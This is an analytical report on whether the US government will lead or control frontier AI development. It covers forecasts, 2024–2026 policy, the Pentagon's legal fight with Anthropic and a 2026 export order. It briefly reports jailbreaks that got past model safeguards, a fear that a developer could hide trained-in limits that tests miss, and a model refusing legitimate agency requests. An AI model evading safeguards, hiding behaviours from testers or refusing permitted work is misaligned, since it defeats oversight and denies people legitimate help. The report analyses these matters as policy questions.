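None of these writers had used a structured method to put a probability on a government project. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, tried to do so in 2025 with a three-hour online workshop. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the workshop, which brought together six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The experts had worked for the Defense Department, a national laboratory, the CIA, the intelligence agencies' research arm and the government divisions of two AI companies.

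#### The question

The workshop was about the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, which IAPS called AIR-10. In principle, one could test for it by giving some research teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which teams had used it. The comparison covers only work on better algorithms and designs, not chips or the engineering of large training runs.

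For a project to count as government-led, the US government had to control the start and end of training and also acquire the finished model, to use as it wished. IAPS gave examples that would not qualify. In one, the president receives a daily report on a training run and can halt it but never does, and the company then releases the model as usual, so the government does not acquire it. In another, a law obliges companies to hand over a copy of any militarily important model, but officials have no say over its training. The two arrangements together might qualify, so soft nationalisation could in principle produce a "government-led project" without anyone launching one.

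Participants had to assume that AIR-10 would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035 and estimate the chance that such a project would build it.

#### The method

IAPS used the IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") protocol, a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. IDEA does not require them to agree at the end.

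Each participant first made a private forecast and wrote down their reasons. The organisers then revealed everyone's answers under pseudonyms, showed the group some historical data, and led a discussion. Afterwards the participants made their final forecasts, and IAPS averaged them.

For the historical data, IAPS had collected 35 past American innovations and checked who had led each one. They fell into five overlapping groups, or reference classes:

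| Reference class | Share led by the government |
|---|---|
| Projects costing more than 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious scientific and engineering goals | 63% |
| Technologies with both helpful and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Earlier AI breakthroughs | 23% |

AIR-10 arguably belongs in all five groups, and the estimate depends heavily on which one seems most relevant. A statistical tool that weighted the groups equally produced 59%, with a range from 21% to 88%. How to classify a case is also open to argument. The aeroplane looks like a private project in the Wright brothers' workshop in 1903, but much less so by 1943, when Boeing and Lockheed were building to government order.

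#### The results

The average forecast was 34%, lower than the government's share in every reference class except AI, so the participants evidently gave much more weight to recent experience than to the Cold War.

Each participant also gave a 90% interval, and these averaged 11% to 61%. IAPS told participants to give the range that would probably contain the answer of a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information anyone could gather. The width therefore shows how much participants thought they might be missing.

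They also divided the 34% among five forms that the project could take:

| Form | Probability | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | The government can use talent from several companies without picking a winner | Rivals may work together badly |
| Contract with one company | 9% | The company gets money and some legal protection for work it already wants to do | The government has to pick a winner |
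| Government laboratory | 4% | The state could ban private AGI research and hire the researchers | Public laboratories are far behind in talent and computing power |
| Nationalisation during development | 4% | A sudden disaster might demand decisive action | Staff might resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A military rival might make a sudden advance | Companies are trying to build the system anyway |

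The two most likely forms make up 23 of the 34 points, and in both, private companies would probably do much of the work. This is close to what Aschenbrenner had in mind when he mentioned Boeing. The low figure for nationalisation supports Convergence's view, but it covers only the case where the state takes over a company partway through building AIR-10. Several participants thought the government would be more likely to seize a model after seeing what it could do, and IAPS would not have counted that as a government-led project.

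Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control such a project if there was one. The military has the budget, and defence would be the main reason for the project. But the Energy Department has more experience of running supercomputers, and military control might exclude the many foreign researchers at the leading companies.

On average, the policy experts put the probability of the project at 40% and the forecasters put it at 28%. With only 11 people, the gap may be due to chance. If it is real, it is hard to know which group to trust. The experts knew how the government works, but people who have spent years in government may overestimate how much it will do. Good forecasters have beaten experts on questions about the following year, but there is little evidence on who does better over a decade.

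Discussion barely changed the forecasts. Eight of the eleven forecasters raised theirs because of the historical data, but mostly by small amounts, and differences in the initial forecasts explained 90% of the variation in the final ones. The forecasters didn't become more confident either, as their average interval was 49 points wide at the beginning and 50 at the end. Three hours may have been too short, but participants in a longer forecasting tournament on existential risks in 2022 also didn't move much closer together.

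Four participants thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow government had organised anything. It would also be easy to miss, because faster research inside a company is much harder to notice than a model that can design a weapon. One participant expected companies to pass the threshold "without any government attention". In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's models are already speeding up research about fifty times in September 2027, a month before the oversight committee exists. That scenario would therefore count as a "no" in the workshop, despite its extensive state control.

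### Why the numbers differ

Other forecasters gave answers ranging from about one in ten to even odds:

| Source | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS workshop | A US government-led project builds the first AIR-10 | Assumes AIR-10 in the US by the end of 2035 | 34% |
| Metaculus | A government project develops the first transformative AI | None soon | 13% |
| Metaculus | The first AGI comes from a government project | None soon | 11% |
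| Metaculus | The US government takes control of any US AI company or project | Before 2029 | 20% |
| Metaculus | Someone launches a "Manhattan/Apollo project" towards AGI | February 2028 | 50% |
| Kalshi | The US government takes operational control of any private AI company or project | Before 2030 | 40% |

The 13% that IAPS quotes for comparison apparently comes from Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), where the figure was 15% in July 2025. Forecasters there estimate each type of group separately, and the six answers added up to 106%, so a difference of two points means very little. The community's forecast for AGI has been steadier. In Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), it gave a government project 10% in October 2024 and 11% two years later.

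Wording does not explain why these numbers are so much lower than the workshop's 34%. Metaculus's questions include projects by any government, China's among them. They also allow for AGI that arrives after 2035, which would give officials longer to organise, and AGI should be harder to overlook than AIR-10. All of this ought to make Metaculus's figures higher. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the first such system is American. If the workshop was right about the American government, the chance of a government project somewhere in the world would be at least

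0.80 × 0.34 ≈ 0.27,

or about twice what Metaculus's forecasters thought. Perhaps they had a stricter idea of what a government project is. Otherwise the two groups really disagreed.

Metaculus' question *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) is different because a yes does not require the government to build anything, or AGI to exist. Taking over one struggling AI company might be enough. The forecast was 20% in late 2025, with 82 forecasters, and 23% in June 2026, with 111.

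The real-money exchange Kalshi had a similar contract at 40% that month, according to Octagon AI. Its deadline is a year later, which accounts for part of the gap. If the chance of a takeover is the same every month, 23% over the 30 months to the end of 2028 becomes

1 − (1 − 0.23)^(42/30) ≈ 0.31

over the 42 months to the end of 2029. That leaves nine points unexplained. Traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, each worth at most a dollar, so a single enthusiast could have moved the price by that much. It had in fact dropped nine points one day in April and recovered them two days later.

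Forecasters gave the highest probability to the easiest event, the launch of a project. Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* a year before Kokotajlo wrote his first story. The community's median date was April 2029 in an early version of the question, November 2027 in October 2025 and February 2028 a year later. Combined with the 11% for AGI, these dates suggest that forecasters expected somebody to announce a major national project but a private company to reach AGI first.

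### Where the forecasts stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, the US government was not leading an AGI project and had not taken over an AI company. Almost none of these forecasts can be scored yet. If a private company builds the first AIR-10 in the United States, the workshop's 34% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.12, while a forecast of 13% would have scored 0.02. If a government project builds it first, the 34% forecast will score 0.44 and a 13% forecast would have scored 0.76.

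Aschenbrenner's deadline for a government project, read generously, runs to the end of 2028. In June 2026 a forecaster posting as Edison graded eight of his predictions, with considerable help from AI, in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026). Edison judged three on track, including the growth of investment and computing power, and left the government project undecided. The one clear failure was the prediction that freely available models would fall far behind, since Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the best American ones.

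Edison thought this weakened the case for the project, because if anyone can download a nearly equal model a few months later, keeping the best one in a secure facility gives the government only a brief advantage. A commenter replied that investors clearly thought the leading companies' lead was worth something, since they were investing heavily in those companies. Aschenbrenner had written that a lead of months might be decisive in a war. If he was right, a gap of three to six months is still worth protecting, and the failed prediction weakens the case for the project less than Edison thought.

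The capability leaps he predicted came roughly on time, as did some frightening incidents, but the sombre consensus he expected in Washington did not fully form. In autumn 2026 President Trump was still promising to "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The forecast of soft nationalisation has been more accurate so far, though it was a safer prediction. In June 2026 the government used export law to make Anthropic temporarily disable its most advanced models, and it arranged to see new models before release. That access is a step towards acquiring finished models, which IAPS's definition requires, but officials still do not decide when training starts or stops.

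Government ownership of AI developers is also now under discussion, which few people expected in 2025. Three of the workshop's participants had thought the political climate ruled out nationalisation. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI suggested the government take 5% of each leading American developer. OpenAI's own 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion. Trump had already talked about a "partnership with the American public", and when TIME later asked him about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might". Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) treated the plan as nationalisation and mocked Republicans for accepting it.

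A 5% government stake in OpenAI would not amount to nationalization. The US government bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and received no seat on its board. A similar holding in OpenAI would entitle the Treasury to some of the profits but give officials no say over training runs. It might even make the government less willing to restrain the company, since doing so could lower the value of its stake.

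The call for an actual government takeover came from the left. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argued in October that a weapon of mass destruction could not stay in the hands of oligarchs, which is close to Aschenbrenner's point about chief executives. Ten days earlier, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) had reported that the leading developers were instead setting up a national structure to govern themselves.

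## United States policy from October 2024 to spring 2026

On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum on how the US military, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories should use the AI that companies were already selling. His 2023 executive order had called for such a policy. The memorandum was nearly 40 pages long and by far the most comprehensive policy of its kind so far, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

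### The National Security Memorandum

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) ordered the security agencies to adopt AI, protect it and test it, treating it as a tool, an asset and a hazard.

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had 30 days to form a working group on procurement. It had to propose changes to federal buying rules within 210 days, so that agencies could buy AI faster and from companies with little experience of government contracts. Every agency that used AI in a national-security system had to have a chief AI officer and inventory its high-impact uses each year.

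To protect the American AI industry, intelligence officials had to review whether they were collecting enough information on foreign threats to it, and to list the points in its supply chain that a foreign state could most plausibly disrupt. The committee that screens foreign investment had to consider whether a deal would reveal how to build powerful models. Biden also made bringing skilled foreigners into the country a national-security priority.

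The AI Safety Institute, a small body that the Commerce Department had set up a year earlier, was to do most of the testing. Within 180 days it was to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies agreed. It would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously by itself, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of cyber abilities, and the Energy Department would test for nuclear knowledge.

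Biden put the list of forbidden uses in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Agencies could not use AI to suppress free speech, an example Axios cited in *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024). They also could not use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or take humans out of the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

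The framework did not ban autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive already allowed them, after senior review, if commanders kept "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The framework also did not ban every kind of large-scale surveillance of Americans, since agencies can lawfully buy a great deal of personal data from brokers. A later president could loosen all these rules without asking Congress. This helps explain why an AI company might want its own limits written into a contract.

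### What the new administration kept and dropped

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's executive order on AI, President Trump signed an order making it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to undo anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with this policy. But he left the National Security Memorandum in force for almost a year and a half.

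In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and still tested for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Its new tasks were to evaluate foreign models and to resist foreign regulation of American ones. Its best-known early report was on DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

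The AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 recommendations, mostly on building data centres, removing regulations and selling American AI abroad. It also warns that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and nuclear weapons. It recommends that CAISI test models for these risks, that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their customers, and that the government fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems. These recommendations placed no duty on the developers of large models.

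In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission. The Energy Department was to connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, train scientific models on it, and use AI agents to run experiments. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. The mission is very different from the project Aschenbrenner predicted, because the leading companies take part as partners and keep control of their own models. Anthropic was one of 24 organisations that signed agreements to take part that December.

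In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, so Trump tried to limit those laws by executive order on 11 December. Under the order, the Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department would list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. A president alone cannot cancel a state law, so the order depended on the courts and on states' need for the money.

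| Measure | Main view of AI | Treatment of AI as a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | Tool, asset and hazard | Voluntary tests before release, and a list of banned uses |
| Order on AI leadership, January 2025 | Asset | None |
| CAISI, June 2025 | Asset and hazard | Voluntary tests, with more attention to foreign models |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Mainly asset | Recommends tests, DNA screening and safety research |
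| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Tool and asset | Almost none |
| Order on state laws, December 2025 | Asset | Tries to remove rules that some states had made |

The new administration therefore still paid attention to dangerous models. It kept the people who tested them, but it dropped the only binding requirement on their developers and tried to stop the states from imposing others. That same week in December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, so he was not consistently protecting AI as an asset either.

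### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The harshest measure the government took against an American AI company in this period arose from a disagreement over a contract and had little to do with dangerous models.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the fullest account of what followed. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. By January 2026, the version of Anthropic's usage policy that applied to the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

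In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued about them by email for three months, while both sides also made their case in public. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum with a subsection titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", which ordered that every AI contract include the clause.

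Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

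At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company, and that no military contractor could do business with it. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day. The formal paperwork came the following week. On the morning of 4 March, after the designation had been signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

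### What a designation does

A supply-chain designation lets officials bypass normal contracting procedure to keep an untrustworthy supplier out of the government's most sensitive systems, according to Just Security's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Two statutes allow it, and Hegseth used both against Anthropic. Lawfare, a website on national-security law, could find only one publicly reported use of either statute before 2026.

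Congress wrote the older power, section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, in response to fears that foreign states would plant malicious code in military equipment. Before using it, the defense secretary must:

1. consult procurement officials
2. find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available
3. tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not do

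Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth's assessment was a four-page memorandum by Michael, the official negotiating the contract. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any alternatives.

The newer power is section 4713 of the procurement code, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It also covers civilian agencies. Challenges to it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which is why two courts are considering the same dispute, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* describes.

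Neither law gave Hegseth everything he had announced on social media:

| Act | What it would bar | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Federal agencies from using Anthropic's products | California court ruled against it in August |
| Hegseth's post | Military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Government concedes it had no legal basis |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national-security systems | California court ruled against it in August |
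| Section 4713 designation | Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon | Appeals court upheld it in September |

The surviving ban applies to products that contractors use "as part of the performance" of a contract, but it is unclear how much that phrase covers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* raises the question of whether it includes an accounting program that runs on Claude. It predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic altogether to be safe, which could extend the ban's effect beyond what the law requires.

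### The case for each side

The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the officers under them decide how the country fights, within the law, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders, at a meeting in December, had expected the military to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, added that commanders face uncertainty if a company reserves control over lawful uses of a system they depend on. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case.

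Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and that it based its two limits on its knowledge of its own product. It did not consider Claude reliable enough to kill without supervision. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for AI that could assemble scattered records on millions of people. Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

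Much of the argument was about what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it. Michael's memorandum warned that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, change or switch off a model running on military systems. The government then argued instead that it feared Anthropic would secretly train limits into a future model before delivery and that the Pentagon's tests would miss them.

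That fear has some basis, because nobody has a reliable way to find every hidden behaviour in a model. But it applies to every developer, as the government conceded. The government distinguished Anthropic from the others by a lack of "trust", and the evidence for that was mostly that the company had argued with the Pentagon in public.

The government's other actions also weakened its case. Within one week, Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and then designated it a threat. In April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, the company's new model, for cyber defence, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was already deploying it.

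### Two courts

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She held that section 3252 did not apply, because it covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" a system. Those words describe hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that the company should have had notice and a chance to respond.

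Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. Once a plaintiff shows that protected speech was a substantial motive, the government must prove that it would have done the same anyway. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government had also said that it would have feared hidden changes whatever the contract said, so signing it on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the punishment. Lin concluded that the refusal to sign could not explain the punishment. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

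On 25 September the appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Neomi Rao, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Section 4713 covers "any person", not only an adversary, and its list of acts ends with "or otherwise manipulate". Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates the product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever the motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions".

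The court gave little attention to the fact that, in the military version of Claude, the two disputed limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. It relied on the company's general practice of training restrictions into its models and on a reasonable fear that it would do so again. That fear had some support, because a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

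Henderson read "manipulate" alongside the neighboring words "sabotage" and "maliciously" and concluded that it requires deceit or hostility. At the May hearing she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", as Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reported. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor whose terms it disliked. National Law Review gives the example of an ordinary software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, because the statute also covers the power to "deny" the government a service.

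The two courts can both be right about the statutes, because the statutes differ, and Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic lacked a bad motive. Their findings on speech, however, are incompatible. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract, noting that it had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and kept negotiating. Each court's account fits part of the record. The Pentagon would probably have left Anthropic alone if the company had accepted the clause in January, but a supplier that refused the clause quietly might well have lost only its contract.

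Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

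The D.C. Circuit had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. His evidence is three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. That is a small sample, and appeals courts refuse nearly all rehearing requests, but most of those requests concern rulings that drew no dissent and did not conflict with another court's judgment.

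### Exclusion as a means of control

Forecasters had expected friction between the Pentagon and the AI companies. One of CSET's three scenarios for 2025 had deep divisions between them, and Page's 2021 survey included questions about employee protests and the value of contracts. The danger in that work was that companies would stop working with the military. No question covered whether the military would exclude a company and tell its other suppliers to do the same.

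Aschenbrenner, Convergence and *AI 2027* examined state control in more depth, but all three described the government bringing companies closer to the state. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic resembles these forecasts, but he did not carry it out.

The designation fits Convergence's broader idea of soft nationalisation well. But Convergence expected the government to take stronger measures as fears about AI grew, whereas Hegseth objected to a company's caution. He saw AI as a tool and wanted fewer limits on it. A forecaster could correctly have predicted that the government would coerce a leading developer by 2026 and easily have been wrong about the purpose.

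Excluding Anthropic had not given the government control over it by late November. The company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue, and more than a hundred business customers asked it what the designation meant for them, but it kept both restrictions. Investors reportedly came to value it at over $900 billion. Exclusion gives the state little leverage over a company that earns most of its money elsewhere. It may have more effect on other suppliers, who now know what can follow a public refusal. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment.

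Trump made part of this approach general policy in June 2026, when he replaced Biden's memorandum. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that anyone seeking to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on needs prior approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* quotes another clause, which directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the new policies. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum promises to respect civil liberties but gives agencies little guidance on how to do so.

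## June 2026: government access before release and an export order on two models

In April 2026, soon after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was extremely good at finding ways to break into computers. The model had identified thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A zero-day is a flaw that a program's makers don't yet know about, so anyone who finds it first can use it before a fix exists.

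Anthropic did not intend its Mythos model to be a hacking tool. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* explains that the model could reveal software flaws faster than defenders could fix them. Anthropic therefore withheld it from the public and gave a preview to about 50 organisations, so that they could repair their software before criminals or foreign spies had anything similar.

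Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of large banks about the danger. Leicht writes that small banks' fears about hacking also drew Bessent into AI policy, where he became one of the most important officials.

Mythos was a milder event than the warning shots Soares and his critics had argued about, because nobody had suffered an attack. A company had tested its own product and published the result. This got the attention of officials who had shown little interest in general warnings about AI, much as one reply to Gooen's 2021 question had suggested it would.

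### The order Trump would not sign

The administration spent the spring arguing about what to do. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order, an early draft of which would have required government review of new models. In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines.

By late May a voluntary version was ready that would let the government see a model 90 days before its release. Trump rejected it a few hours before the planned signing ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had reportedly led the opposition.

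Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Its main change was to shorten the period from 90 days to 30, which Sacks called a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic widened access to Mythos the same day, from roughly 50 organisations to 200.

### Executive Order 14409

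The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is only five pages long. Its central part is a procedure for new models:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are above it. These are "covered frontier models".
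2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen their own defences, particularly in critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

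The 30 days therefore come before the partners get access. Some news reports wrongly placed them immediately before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners' stage may last.

The Treasury also had to work with the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. If several companies use powerful models to search the same widely used program, they may all report the same flaw while nobody checks other programs. The clearinghouse was to divide up the searching, confirm that the flaws were real, rank them by urgency and help distribute the repairs. Companies and infrastructure operators would join voluntarily.

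The Congressional Research Service gives 2 July as the deadline for the clearinghouse, new instructions for protecting civilian government networks and a search for grant money. The classified tests, the voluntary framework for developers and an expanded hiring scheme were due by 1 August. Trump provided no new money for any of this, and the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund the clearinghouse in the coming year.

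Section 3 ends with a clause under which nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. This is narrower than the ban on licensing that summaries of the order often describe, and the difference became important ten days later. The clause does not take away powers that agencies already have under other laws, and a later clause expressly preserves them.

#### A threshold based on ability

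Trump's threshold depends on what a model can do, whereas Biden's reporting duty began at a set amount of training compute. The change addresses two of the main criticisms of the compute threshold, because a small model that hacks unusually well can now qualify, and so can one that owes its skill to fine-tuning or to longer reasoning after training.

The disadvantage of a secret threshold is that a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model meets it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares it with older export rules on encryption, which set public limits, such as key length in bits, while officials kept their code-breaking methods secret. A company could tell whether it needed a licence without learning anything that would help a spy. She similarly proposes a public screen for AI, based on compute or listed abilities, followed by classified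 tests. This seems a sensible compromise, although a detailed public list of hacking abilities might show rivals which ones the NSA considers most valuable.

### The label and the choice

Christopher Koopman, head of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, objected that the scheme was only partly voluntary. A company chooses whether to hand over its model, he argued, but the NSA decides whether the model is "covered", using a test the company can neither see nor contest.

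He is right about the text. Officials have to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and there is no appeal. In practice, the NSA would probably need a developer's help to test a model that nobody outside the company has used, so the label is unavoidable mainly for models already on sale. The order also attaches no duty or penalty to the label. It could still do harm if customers or insurers treated it as a sign of danger, or if another agency used it to justify applying some other power.

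Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more worried about how partners would be chosen. He told The Register that if officials help decide who gets the best models first, they could use that influence against companies in conflict with the administration. The order has no criteria for choosing partners, so it would not prevent this.

The order's defenders saw the lack of compulsion as its main virtue. Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, praised its "voluntary and phased approach" in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. The order was also voluntary partly for legal reasons. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, new or existing, that allowed it, and the order cites no such statute.

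According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, Anthropic and OpenAI both called the order an important step, and OpenAI on the same day asked for much more, including compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI's motive is commercial as well as sincere, since rich companies can bear compulsory tests more easily and the tests might keep cheap Chinese models out of the United States.

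Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* collects comments from specialists at the think tank that ran the 2025 forecasting workshop. They also welcomed the order but found several gaps. The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could help make a pathogen might not qualify. The framework starts with a planned release, but companies use their best models internally first and may never release some of them. A small hospital with access to a powerful model still needs someone who knows how to use it.

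The order's gap on internal use may be its most serious. A company might well choose not to release a model that speeds up its own research, and the order gives it no reason to tell the government about that model.

### The letter of 12 June

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use, alongside the related Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity. Fable had safeguards meant to stop people from using its hacking abilities. On 10 June Amodei published an essay calling for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists the four dangers he wanted models tested for: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also thought the government should be able to block a model that failed, with protection against political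 favouritism.

Two days later the government blocked both of his models by other means. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent about it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a scramble of about 24 hours that ended with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sending Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday.

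From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world. The term covers everyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including any on Anthropic's own staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It had no quick way to find out every user's nationality, so Americans lost access too.

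#### What had gone wrong

The two sides gave conflicting accounts of the weakness. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, said that it made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

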